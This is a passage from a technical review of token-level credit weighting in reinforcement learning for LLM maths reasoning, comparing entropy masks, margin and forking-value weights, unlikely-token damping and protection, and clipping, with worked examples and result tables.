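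The term has less effect on average than one would expect from these numbers. Unless the cap applies, its value is the same whichever token the model samples at that position. Adding the same amount to every candidate token's advantage leaves the expected gradient unchanged at the first update on a batch, for the same reason that effects on entropy cancel when all answers have the same advantage. In the previous section's ten-sample batch, the term adds 0.321 to every advantage, and the total entropy change stays at −0.76. Any systematic effect must therefore have another source, such as the cap, which limits the term differently for right and wrong answers when their advantages differ in size, or clipping at later updates. In a real batch, most contexts occur only once, so the cancellation is incomplete and the term also adds noise that favours whichever tokens the model sampled.

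The reported gains are modest in average accuracy and less regular in pass@256. These are the GRPO results, in per cent:

| Base model and test | Average accuracy | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 11.9 → 12.6 | 46.7 → 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2025 | 10.7 → 11.8 | 50.0 → 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 30.9 → 33.7 | 83.3 → 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.3 → 17.6 | 57.4 → 63.6 |

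Each test has 30 questions, so one question accounts for 3.3 points of pass@256. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@256 of 66.7 on AIME 2024, higher than after either kind of training. The entropy term reduced this drop but did not eliminate it.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*, change the reward before computing advantages. With their settings, token $t$ of a correct answer receives

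$$1 + 0.1\,\frac{H_{i,t}}{\bar H_t}$$

where $\bar H_t$ is the average entropy at token number $t$ over all correct answers that are at least that long. Suppose three correct answers have entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.2 at this point. Their rewards are 1.017, 1.083 and 1.200, and the bonus averages 0.1 whatever the entropies. Wrong answers use inverse entropy instead, so with the same three entropies the rewards are −1.234, −1.047 and −1.019, and the most confident token takes the largest penalty. GTPO then normalises the positive rewards over the batch, with tokens in wrong answers counted as zero, and treats the penalties in the same way. The zeros are essential. If the average covered correct answers alone, subtracting it would turn their less uncertain tokens into penalised ones.

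Comparing tokens across answers by their token number is hard to justify. The 300th token of one answer may open a new argument while the 300th token of another, perhaps to a different question, finishes a word. Tan and colleagues list two alternatives, comparing tokens within an answer or across the whole batch, and leave open which is best. Using inverse entropy is also a problem because so many positions have almost zero entropy. A token with entropy 0.0001 has an inverse of 10,000, so it receives nearly all of the extra penalty available at its token number.

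Their results on AIME 2024 include a rerun of the 80/20 mask:

| Method | 7B, avg@32 | 7B, pass@32 | 32B, avg@32 | 32B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.4 | 46.0 | 29.2 | 46.3 |
| *DAPO* | 21.2 | 35.5 | 34.1 | 59.0 |
| *DAPO* with the 80/20 mask | 30.8 | 54.2 | 34.7 | 64.1 |
| GTPO | 34.2 | 64.9 | 35.2 | 68.9 |

On the 7B model, GTPO's pass@32 is 10.7 points above the mask's and 29.4 points above *DAPO*'s. Tan and colleagues emphasise the larger gap, but *DAPO* did worse than plain GRPO on this test. On the 32B model, GTPO's average accuracy is only half a point above the mask's on the same test, though it is 3.7 points above on AIME 2025.

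### Whether the boost speeds up collapse

Hao and colleagues object that boosting uncertain positions can make entropy fall faster. Entropy both rises and falls most at these positions, so a larger weight amplifies the change in either direction. In the ten-sample batch, doubling the weight of the position doubles every row of the table, and the mean entropy change goes from −0.076 to −0.152. Over the first 50 steps of training, Hao and colleagues found that tokens at higher-entropy positions did undergo larger changes in entropy. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the additive entropy term and with GTPO. Once entropy began to fall, it fell faster with either method than with plain GRPO.

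Their explanation doesn't fully account for the additive term, which softens penalties, strengthens rewards, and largely cancels out on average. Their observation does match the log in *Reasoning with Exploration*, where entropy after 2,000 steps was 0.17 with the term and 0.34 without it. Removing the raised clipping limit from the baseline lowered entropy to 0.03, which the paper describes as a true collapse.

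*Reasoning with Exploration* predates the objection but partly answers it. Its method is meant to make the model confident about taking exploratory steps, not to raise entropy everywhere. As the model becomes confident, entropy at those steps drops and the added term shrinks. The trained model used more connecting words and self-checks than the baseline, with lower entropy at both, and its answers were longer but no more repetitive. Both sides find that entropy falls faster, but they disagree about whether this is a fault when pass@256 mostly goes up.

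The 80/20 mask also concentrates the update on uncertain positions, yet it kept entropy higher. This may be the same amplification, but of an upward trend. Wang and colleagues used *DAPO*'s raised clipping limit, which lets more entropy-raising updates through. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a later *DAPO* run on Qwen3-8B in which entropy first collapsed, then climbed, and stayed above 3 nats after step 263. A mask that amplifies an upward trend would raise entropy further. Boosting uncertain positions also boosts the unlikely tokens sampled there, which other rules deliberately damp.

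### Different treatment for right and wrong answers

The 80/20 mask penalises wrong answers mainly at their uncertain positions. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that these are the wrong positions to penalise, because the model could still have reached a right answer from there. For each of two models, they took right and wrong answers to 20 maths problems, picked 32-token stretches with high or low entropy, and had the model generate 64 continuations from just before each stretch.

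| Qwen3-4B, original answer | Right when continued from a low-entropy stretch | From a high-entropy stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Successes that passed through uncertain stretches were harder to repeat, and failures were easier to escape from uncertain stretches than from confident ones. The 8B model gave the same pattern. Yeo and colleagues therefore reverse the preference with the sign of the advantage:

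$$w_{i,t} = \frac{e^{\kappa\,\text{sign}(A_i)\,h_{i,t}}}{\text{mean over the answer}}$$

Here $h$ is the position's entropy, rescaled so that the batch's 10th percentile becomes 0 and its 90th becomes 1. The weighting rewards right answers most at uncertain positions and penalizes wrong answers most at confident ones. In terms of the four cases, this weakens penalties at uncertain positions, where unlikely tokens are sampled most often, and penalizing unlikely tokens lowers entropy.

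With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 31.0% accuracy over six maths tests, compared with 24.5% with GRPO and 25.4% with the additive entropy term. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 34.0%, compared with 26.8% and 27.3%. The gain over GRPO was only one to two points on two models that had already learned to reason at length.

### Flat tails and close calls

The mask can select the wrong positions because the flat tails mentioned earlier raise entropy without a real fork. Suppose one token has probability 0.8 and a thousand others share the remaining 0.2 equally. The entropy is 1.88 nats, mostly from the tail. At another position, two tokens have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. The entropy there is only 0.65 nats, although the second token could easily be sampled and may lead to a different argument. With a threshold of 0.672 nats, the 80/20 mask would keep the first position and drop the second.

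*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces entropy with the margin $M = p_1 - p_2$ between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. Its method, MCPO, scores a position 1 when the margin is 0.3 or less and 0 when it is 0.9 or more, with a linear decrease in between. The long-tailed position has a margin of about 0.8 and scores 0.17, while the close call has a margin of 0.3 and scores 1. MCPO then uses this score in the weighting formula of Yeo and colleagues, with $\kappa = \ln 4$, so in a right answer the close call has a raw weight of 4 and the long-tailed position has a raw weight of 1.26. Because the thresholds are fixed, a position's score does not depend on the rest of the batch. But the margin has a weakness too, because the model draws a less likely token one time in five at the long-tailed position, and MCPO largely disregards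 what follows from those draws.

In short training runs on 2,048 problems, MCPO raised the average accuracy of MiniCPM5-2B-Base, a small open model, from 29.4% to 35.95% across six tests. It beat GRPO with each of five random selections of training problems, and the 95% interval for the gain is 4.1 to 9.0 points. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 4.75 points across three selections, which are too few to be conclusive. On the smaller model, MCPO's lead grew to 13.8 points at pass@32, and most of the improvement came on problems that GRPO solved only some of the time.

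The experiments compared MCPO only with plain GRPO, so these gains do not show that the margin is a better selector than entropy. They also included no run with random scores, so the benefit might not depend on which tokens receive the credit. Part of MCPO's advantage may be that it avoided the shrinkage in answer length that occurred in some GRPO runs. Its two largest gains came against GRPO runs whose answers had shrunk to 652 and 831 tokens. MiniCPM's answers averaged 3,275 tokens with MCPO and 1,208 with GRPO, and accuracy and length had a correlation of 0.87 across MiniCPM's ten runs.

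### Ranking tokens within each answer

Neither entropy nor the margin measures whether a choice affects the result. A choice between two equally likely synonyms has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does a choice between two equally likely methods of proof, one of which usually fails. Zhao and colleagues define the forking value $\nu$ of a position as the variance of the chance of success across the possible next tokens. It is zero for the synonyms, and 0.09 for the methods of proof if they succeed 80% and 20% of the time.

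They prove that the expected forking values along an answer add up to $V(1-V)$, where $V$ is the model's overall chance of answering the question correctly. If the chance is 50%, the total is 0.25, and the choice of method accounts for 36% of it. They also split the forking value into two factors:

$$\nu = C\kappa, \qquad C = 1 - \sum_v \pi_v^2$$

$C$ is the probability that two independent draws give different tokens, and $\kappa$ here is half the average squared gap in success between two draws that differ. For the two methods of proof, $C$ is 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.18. The trainer can calculate $C$ from the next-token probabilities, but estimating $\kappa$ requires many extra continuations. Since $\nu$ cannot exceed $C/2$, the choice of token cannot have much influence on success at a position where the model is nearly certain.

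Zhao and colleagues estimated forking values for Qwen3-8B-Base by generating continuations from several alternative tokens. The 20% of positions with the highest entropy in each answer held 68% of the forking value in right answers and 63% in wrong ones. This supports the premise of the 80/20 mask more directly than the mask's accuracy results do. The consequence factor $\kappa$ was roughly the same across most ranks, but about six times larger in the top 0.25%.

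CreditFilter turns the measurement into a weight. It ranks the tokens of each answer by entropy, with $q$ running from near 0 for the most uncertain to 1 for the least, and multiplies the advantage by

$$w(q) = \max\left(2^{-q/\lambda},\; \varepsilon\right)$$

For right answers, $\lambda$ is 0.10 and the floor $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so the weight is 0.5 a tenth of the way down the ranking, 0.25 at a fifth, and 0.1 from about a third onwards. For wrong answers, $\lambda$ is 0.14 and there is no floor. Flat tails can still distort the ranking, because positions are ranked by entropy. Ranking by $C$ would reverse the order of the two example positions, since $C$ is 0.36 for the long tail and 0.46 for the close call.

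The original mask uses a single threshold for the whole batch, so it can keep most tokens of a long, wrong answer where the model was uncertain and none from a short, right answer where it was confident. This shifts credit between answers as well as within them. Ranking tokens within each answer addresses this weakness. When Zhao and colleagues applied the 20% rule to each answer separately, with all other settings fixed, accuracy on three tests was 8 to 13 points higher than with the batch threshold.

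Averaged over three orderings of the training data, the full method compares with *DAPO* as follows:

| Test | *DAPO* | CreditFilter |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.3 ± 10.7 | 86.0 ± 2.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 22.1 ± 5.0 | 32.6 ± 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 ± 3.2 | 25.8 ± 3.5 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations between runs. They are so large that a difference of a few points between single runs, which most papers on these methods compare, is hard to interpret. CreditFilter also trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO because its answers were longer, but it still led when the two were compared at equal training tokens.

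Part of the gain comes from something other than the weights: CreditFilter also shrinks the advantage of right answers on questions that the model mostly solves. Without this damping, it still beat *DAPO* by about 5 to 6 points on the two AIME tests but lost about 4 on MATH500, and more than a tenth of its answers hit the length limit unfinished. The ranking of the tokens also matters. A random ranking ended only 1 to 4 points above *DAPO*, and a reversed one, which favours the most confident tokens, drove entropy down to 0.01. As a safeguard, CreditFilter gradually returns to equal weights as entropy in the batch rises from 1.5 to 3 nats. Zhao and colleagues suspect that at such levels many uncertain tokens are interchangeable wording.

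### Selecting by the size of the gradient

Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, ask which tokens contribute most to the update. They keep the top 20% by

$$\delta_{i,t} = \left|H_{i,t}\, r_{i,t}\, c_{i,t}\, A_i\right|$$

with an extra term when the algorithm penalises distance from a reference model. The importance ratio, clipping factor and advantage are those in the sum over tokens, and entropy stands in for the length of the log-probability gradient, which is expensive to compute for every token. A clipped token scores zero, so it cannot take up a place in the selection.

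The score also favours tokens from the rarer outcome. If fifteen of sixteen answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.26 and the wrong one has an advantage of −3.87. A token with entropy 0.1 in the wrong answer then scores higher than a token with entropy 1.4 in a right one.

On Qwen2.5-Math models, average accuracy over five maths tests was:

| Model and algorithm | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Top 20% by GMTS score |
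|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, *DAPO* | 41.1 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 38.8 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| 7B, *DAPO* | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.1 |
| 7B, GRPO | 49.5 | 46.4 | 49.8 |

In the maths runs, GMTS beat the entropy mask by 1.3 to 3.4 points, but it beat training on every token by only 0.4 to 2.1. Its average scores on programming and commonsense tests were also higher than both alternatives'. The maths runs made one update per batch, so the importance ratio was 1 and clipping never applied. In the *DAPO* runs, the score was therefore entropy times the size of the advantage. Lv and colleagues report a further gain of 1.85 points over the entropy mask on Qwen3-8B, but they copied the baseline scores from Wang and colleagues, who allowed answers five times as long in training.

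Entropy is a good proxy for gradient length only when the model samples the likely token. At a position where two tokens have probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, the gradient has length 1.41 if the model samples the unlikely token, about a thousand times longer than if it samples the likely one. The entropy is the same in both cases. GMTS therefore misses unlikely tokens sampled at confident positions, even though their gradients are among the largest.

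### Attention entropy

Li and colleagues use the word entropy for a different quantity. When a language model produces a token, its attention mechanism assigns weights $a_j$ to the $N$ earlier positions it can draw on. Their attention entropy measures how widely these weights are spread:

$$H^{\text{att}} = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \ln a_j$$

The measure increases with the number of earlier positions that the token draws on. It is nearly unrelated to uncertainty about the next token, with a correlation of −0.19 over about 98,000 tokens.

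Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on either all tokens or a selected fifth of them, and averaged accuracy over four maths tests. Training on all tokens gave 34.4%, a random fifth 33.7%, and the fifth with the highest next-token entropy 34.35%. Training on the fifth with the lowest attention entropy was stable but reached only 31.7%. When they used the fifth with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed into very short or degenerate answers. The other three runs scored 12.3% on AIME, against 5.8% with all tokens, but this comparison is weak evidence about the method because it leaves out the failed runs. Li and colleagues treat it only as a hint that these tokens contain something useful for hard problems.

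Their own training rule keeps every token, but gives more weight at first to those with low attention entropy and gradually shifts weight to those with high attention entropy. Accuracy rose to between 37.2% and 37.4%, depending on whether they measured attention in a shallow, middle or deep layer. The best layer differed from test to test, so attention entropy does not give a single ranking of which tokens matter.

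## Damping, filtering or protecting unlikely tokens

A rule based on entropy treats a position the same way whichever token the model sampled there. Other rules depend on the probability of the sampled token, and researchers disagree about what to do when that probability is low. Yang, Luo and colleagues (*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, 2025) reduce the influence of unlikely tokens because their large gradients interfere with learning from the rest. Huang, Xu and colleagues (*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, 2025) protect some of them because they keep the model exploring. Liu, He and colleagues (*STAPO*, 2026) drop a tiny share that they regard as harmful accidents.

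### Why unlikely tokens have large gradients

An update changes the sampled token's logit in proportion to $1-p$. If the token already had a probability of 0.99, there is little left to change. If it had 0.01, almost all the probability lies elsewhere. Yang and colleagues show that the length of the gradient with respect to the logits lies between two multiples of $1-p$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N-1}}\;|m|\,(1-p)\;\le\;\lVert\delta\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{2}\;|m|\,(1-p)$$

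$N$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $m$ is the product of the token's weight, clipping factor, importance ratio and advantage. The gradient is shortest when the other candidates share the remaining probability equally, and longest when one of them has all of it. At the position with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, if $m$ is 1, the gradient's length is 0.37 for the most likely candidate and 1.16 for the least likely. A token with probability 0.01 has a gradient roughly a hundred times as long as one with probability 0.99.

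Yang and colleagues extend both bounds to earlier layers by assuming that each layer stretches or shrinks a gradient by a bounded factor. The lower bound is doubtful there, because the last layer turns a few thousand numbers into more than 100,000 logits, so the gradients of different logits can partly cancel when they pass back through it. In their measurements, which are better evidence, the length of the gradient over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to $1-p$.

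Unlikely tokens produce larger gradients, but the model samples them less often, so they do not necessarily contribute more in total. In a thousand draws at a position with two possible tokens, of probabilities 0.999 and 0.001, the lengths of the 999 short gradients add up to about 1.41, the same as the length of the one long gradient. But the long gradient comes from a single draw and is scaled by that one answer's advantage, so unlikely tokens supply much of the noise in an update.

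### How an update reaches tokens that it leaves out

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of this imbalance using Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the model must work out from islanders' statements who always tells the truth and who always lies. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, they sorted tokens into four probability bands and measured how much a single update changed the token probabilities in each band, averaging over ten batches.

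When Yang and colleagues updated only tokens with probability below 0.25, the probabilities in all four bands changed in nearly the same pattern as in a full update. Tokens above 0.75 contributed nothing to that update, but their probabilities changed more than when the model was trained on them alone. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the rewarded tokens above 0.75 became more likely, so the reward did not reliably raise their probability.

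The cause is that all positions share the model's parameters. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) analyses this with a first-order approximation, in which the change in one token's log-probability is a sum over every token in the batch:

$$\Delta \ln p_j \approx \eta\sum_k m_k\,\langle g_j, g_k\rangle$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability with respect to all parameters, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two gradients are long and point the same way. Masking token $j$ removes only the term with $k=j$, so the other terms still change its probability.

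In a small example, the other terms can outweigh a token's own. Suppose three candidates have probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 at one position, and the model samples the first in a rewarded answer. At the position from the earlier example, where the same candidates have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it samples the third in a penalised answer. Both advantages have size 1. Consider only the last layer, and suppose the model's representations of the two positions have length 1 and an inner product of 0.5. The 0.9 token's own reward raises its log-probability by 0.015 per unit step, while the penalty at the other position raises it by about 0.053. As a token's probability $p$ approaches 1, its effect on itself shrinks in proportion to $(1-p)^2$, but another token's effect on it shrinks only in proportion to $1-p$.

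Here the two effects agree, but in other cases they conflict. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* reports that the coupling is concentrated among low-confidence occurrences of the same token. The coupling requires both similar internal representations and similar next-token distributions. Masking one occurrence of "wait" may therefore do little to preserve its probability if the batch penalises several others in similar contexts. The four-case table leaves out these indirect effects.

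### Advantage Reweighting and Lopti

The first remedy from Yang and colleagues, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by a weight that rises with its probability:

$$A'_{i,t} = \left[\alpha\,p_{i,t} + (1-\alpha)\right]A_i$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, a token with probability 0.99 keeps 99.7% of its advantage and one with probability 0.01 keeps 70.3%. This only reduces the ratio of the unlikely token's gradient length to the likely token's from about 99 to about 70. In the earlier ten-sample batch, the mean entropy change per token goes from −0.076 to −0.060, because the unlikely tokens, which are damped most, lowered entropy on balance.

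The second remedy, Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti), makes two passes over each batch. The first updates the model using only tokens with probability at or below a threshold $\eta$, usually 0.5, and the second uses only the others. The order matters because the first pass also changes the probabilities of the likely tokens. The second pass then changes a rewarded likely token more if the first pass lowered its probability, because its gradient has grown, and less if the first pass raised it. The extra pass made training steps 40% to 45% slower.

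On the puzzles, Yang and colleagues report relative gains over GRPO for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct of 35.9% with Advantage Reweighting, 38.5% with Lopti and 46.2% with both. They also give accuracies for REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each question's group:

| Method | 3B model, accuracy | 7B model, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 23% | 56% |
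| With Advantage Reweighting | 34% | 67% |
| With Lopti | 29% | 72% |
| With both | 41% | 79% |

These differences are large but come from one random seed. With GRPO, the gap was small on puzzles with few inhabitants and widened as the number of inhabitants grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that right answers to hard puzzles are rare, so failing to reinforce the likely tokens in those answers harms training more.

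Gains in mathematics were much smaller. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on two sets of problems, and six scores from five tests were averaged. Advantage Reweighting raised the average from 39.0 to 40.0 with the first training set and from 39.8 to 41.1 with the second, and Lopti raised it to 39.6 and 40.7. On AIME 2024, average accuracy fell by about two points with either method on the first set and rose by two to four on the second. Combining the methods brought no further gain.

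In further puzzle runs testing this explanation, masking likely tokens made GRPO much worse, so their small gradients still matter. This result is in tension with the 80/20 mask. With the order of Lopti's passes reversed, results were worse than with plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth of five epochs. The reversed version makes as many updates as Lopti, so the extra updates cannot explain Lopti's gain.

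The methods need careful tuning. On the puzzles, $\alpha$ had to lie between 0.2 and 0.3 and $\eta$ between 0.3 and 0.5, and values outside these ranges could give worse results than GRPO. The best $\alpha$ was 0.1 for mathematics and for the puzzles under REINFORCE++, so a good setting for one task or algorithm may not suit another.

Later work found further risks in treating tokens differently based on their probability. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. Raising the weight of tokens with probability below 0.1 by 20% caused a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed during training and those computed when generating answers. Lowering their weight could have the same effect.

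Removing unlikely tokens can be worse than damping them. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) call a token unlikely when its probability is below $\sum_v \pi_v^2$. This threshold is 0.54 at the three-candidate position and lower where the distribution is flatter. When they trained SmolLM3-3B on mathematics using only tokens above the threshold, training collapsed rapidly. Using only tokens below the threshold was more stable but earned less reward than an ordinary baseline with lenient clipping.

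### Protecting words such as "wait"

Damping unlikely tokens could also suppress useful changes of direction. Huang and colleagues study words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which they call reasoning sparks because they can open a new line of argument. During GRPO training, the model stopped sampling these words at low probability and produced them mostly where it already gave them high probability, so "wait" appeared routinely and no longer marked a real change of direction.

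An ordinary entropy bonus did not solve this. Irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" became more common among the unlikely tokens the model sampled, and accuracy collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO. One difficulty is that rewarding one unlikely token can raise the probability of others. If the model samples the 0.1 candidate at the three-candidate position and earns a reward, the 0.2 candidate also becomes more likely, because the update takes probability only from the 0.7 candidate.

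Huang and colleagues found a partial way to separate useful words from noise. Among candidates with probabilities below 0.1, words such as "wait" had a higher average probability than irrelevant ones throughout training. Their method, Low-probability Regularization or Lp-Reg, uses this difference in three steps:

1. At each position, discard every candidate whose probability is at most 2% of the leading candidate's.
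2. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. The result is a proxy distribution without the presumed noise.
3. Subtract a penalty for the divergence from the proxy to the current distribution, but only if the sampled token is among the least likely in the batch, survived the filter and belongs to a penalised answer.

The penalty is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{proxy}}(v)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

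It grows without limit if a candidate in the proxy loses all its probability. "Least likely" means the lowest 1% of sampled probabilities for one model and the lowest 0.5% for another. The restriction to penalised answers addresses the concern that training penalises "wait" too often merely because it appears in many failed attempts.

Suppose the leading candidate has probability 0.80, "wait" has 0.05 and fifteen other tokens have 0.01 each. The cut-off is 0.016, so the filter discards the fifteen. The proxy gives the leading candidate 0.941 and "wait" 0.059. If the model samples "wait" in an answer with advantage −1, the ordinary update changes its logit by −0.95 per unit step. At the first update on the batch, the Lp-Reg penalty adds only 0.009 to that logit, but adds 0.141 to the logit of the leading candidate. The penalty therefore starts by moving probability from the discarded tokens,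 mostly to the leading candidate. If the trainer reuses the batch, the proxy stays fixed, so the penalty protects "wait" more strongly as "wait" becomes less likely.

Huang and colleagues compared Lp-Reg with other methods using both one and eight updates per batch. The figures are average accuracies over five maths tests, in per cent:

| Method | Qwen3-14B, one update | Qwen3-14B, eight | Qwen2.5-32B, one update | Qwen2.5-32B, eight |
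|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4 | 51.1 | 48.6 | 47.3 |
| 80/20 mask | 57.5 | 55.9 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| Raised clipping limit | not applicable | 56.2 | not applicable | 51.5 |
| KL-Cov | not applicable | 57.3 | not applicable | 50.0 |
| Lp-Reg | 60.2 | 57.1 | 52.5 | 50.6 |

Lp-Reg performed best with one update per batch but not with eight. Direct protection of "wait" does not easily explain this, because with one update the proxy has no time to diverge from the model. Trimming the tail at these positions, together with effects on other positions, may account for more of the gain. The table also reports each method's best score during training, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate widely.

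Huang and colleagues trained the 32B model with Lp-Reg for 3,000 steps without a collapse. In the 14B run, entropy fell at first, rose gradually as accuracy improved, and then levelled off. When they removed the noise filter, entropy rose sharply and accuracy collapsed. A fixed probability threshold worked less well than the relative one but better than GRPO. When they applied the same penalty at the 1% of positions with the highest entropy, instead of to the least likely tokens, entropy spiked and then collapsed.

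### Silencing rare tokens in right answers

Liu and colleagues worry about the opposite error, in which training rewards a rare token that did nothing to make the answer right. One of their examples is a solution containing the false equation 6901 = 67 × 103 − 1. The model had given the minus sign a probability of only 0.02%, but GRPO reinforced it because the final answer was right.

Their method, STAPO, masks a token if it meets three conditions:

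- The answer has a positive advantage.
- The token's probability is below 0.002.
- The position's entropy is in the lowest 75% among such rare tokens in rewarded answers in the mini-batch.

Liu and colleagues argue that a rare token at an uncertain position may be real exploration, whereas one at a confident position is more likely to be an accident of sampling. They also argue that rare tokens have larger gradients at confident positions. That difference is limited, because a very rare token's gradient has a length of about 1.41 at a nearly certain position and just over 1 at a very uncertain one. The first argument is therefore the stronger reason for the entropy condition.

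After the start of training, STAPO masked less than 0.01% of tokens. Each batch has 2,048 answers, so if they averaged 5,000 tokens, STAPO would remove at most about 1,000 of roughly ten million tokens.

STAPO is built on JustRL, a simple recipe that includes *DAPO*'s raised clipping limit. Liu and colleagues tested the trained Qwen3 models in two ways. The first sampled from the model's full distribution. The second lowered the temperature to 0.7 and sampled only from the likeliest candidates that together held 90% of the probability. These are average accuracies over six maths tests, in per cent:

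| Base model | Full distribution, JustRL → STAPO | Tail cut off, JustRL → STAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 31.1 → 36.9 | 34.7 → 36.7 |
| 8B | 50.7 → 61.0 | 56.4 → 60.2 |
| 14B | 55.7 → 67.8 | 66.7 → 67.8 |

On the 14B model, the gain shrinks from 12 points to one when the least likely tokens are excluded from sampling during the test. Much of STAPO's benefit at full sampling therefore seems to come from drawing fewer bad tokens, which a user can also achieve by changing the sampling settings. The remaining gain of one to four points is better evidence that the model learned to reason more accurately. STAPO also had a higher average than both GRPO and the 80/20 mask in every comparison.

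Entropy exploded with JustRL and the 80/20 mask, collapsed with GRPO, and stayed stable with STAPO. The direct effect of so few tokens probably doesn't explain this, because where the model is nearly certain of the next token, even an update on an unlikely one changes entropy very little. STAPO's effect may therefore depend partly on how rewarding unlikely tokens that were sampled by chance changes the model's predictions at other positions.

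Masking every rare token in rewarded answers caused entropy to collapse, as expected from the four-case table. Masking only the rare tokens at the most uncertain positions also hurt accuracy. But masking a random selection of rare tokens came closer to STAPO as the share masked increased. STAPO masks three-quarters of the rare tokens in rewarded answers by default, so which quarter is kept may matter less than keeping some of them.

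### Telling a useful rare token from an error

Some tokens that Liu and colleagues list as spurious are harmless. In one solution, the model wrote "calculation" where it usually preferred "code", "program" or "solution". In another, it divided candies "between" 21 people instead of "among" them. "Calculation" had a probability of 0.012%, lower than that of the false minus sign. Several other words were plausible at that position, where the entropy was about 1.1 nats, so even probability and entropy together did not identify an error.

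*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares a token's surprisal with the entropy of its position. Its method, TACO, reduces the credit of a rewarded token if the surprisal exceeds the entropy by more than 4.6 nats. A token with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. TACO would not change its weight at a position with entropy 2.65, but would reduce it to 0.19 at a position with entropy 0.01.

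Lou and colleagues also tested Advantage Reweighting and STAPO in the same set-up, with three runs of each method. The scores average six maths and two science tests, in per cent:

| Model | GRPO | Advantage Reweighting | STAPO | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 29.6 | 29.3 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 | 44.3 | 44.9 | 46.3 |

The averages had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points between runs. Advantage Reweighting and STAPO gained at most about one point over GRPO. That is close to Advantage Reweighting's original gains in mathematics, but STAPO gained about 5 to 7 points over GRPO in its own maths experiments. Shorter training may explain part of that difference, because STAPO can help more once its baseline has started to break down. Lou and colleagues trained for 200 to 300 steps with answers of up to 4,096 tokens, while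 Liu and colleagues continued one run past 3,000 steps and allowed answers of about 15,000 tokens.

In single runs on the 1.7B model, TACO scored 31.7. Versions that used only the token's probability or only entropy scored 29.8 and 28.5, respectively. Setting the selected tokens' credit to zero scored 29.1, so keeping some credit for rare tokens helped. Reducing the credit of random tokens by the same amounts scored 27.0.

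These results support judging rarity in context, but they do not show that TACO finds errors. Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rewarded answers from the 1.7B model, and it marked about 1,900 to 3,100 tokens at each checkpoint they analysed. Such errors need not be rare tokens, since a model can give a wrong token high probability partway through a solution and still recover later.

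It is also unclear how much training would lose by ignoring the rarest tokens. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) looked at positions where reinforcement learning had greatly changed a model's next-token distribution. After *DAPO* training, only about 5% of the tokens that had become the most likely at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the original model, though the paper notes that these few may still matter for reasoning. A direct test of whether a rare token helped would compare how often the model succeeds after that token and after the alternatives. This would require a lot of compute to generate extra continuations, like those used for the forking values of Zhao and colleagues.

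## Clipping as a built-in mask, and why opposite rules both reported gains

Ordinary clipping already masks some tokens, most of them unlikely, before any special rule applies. A method that damps or protects unlikely tokens therefore acts on the tokens that clipping leaves, and that set depends on the number of updates per batch.

### Why clipping falls on unlikely tokens

Suppose training rewards two tokens and reuses the batch. The first token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.013 and the second's from 0.90 to 0.93. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.30 and 1.03, so with the common limit of 1.2, clipping drops the first token from the remaining updates and keeps the second. Yet the second token gained ten times as much probability, and its log-odds also rose more, by 0.39 against 0.27. The second token can never reach the limit, nor can any other token that starts above 0.833,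 because 1.2 times its starting probability is more than 1.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) derives how the spread of the ratio depends on a token's probability $p$. The derivation assumes that an update changes every logit by a random amount, independently and with the same variance $\sigma^2$. For small changes and a temperature of 1, the ratio of token $a$ is then

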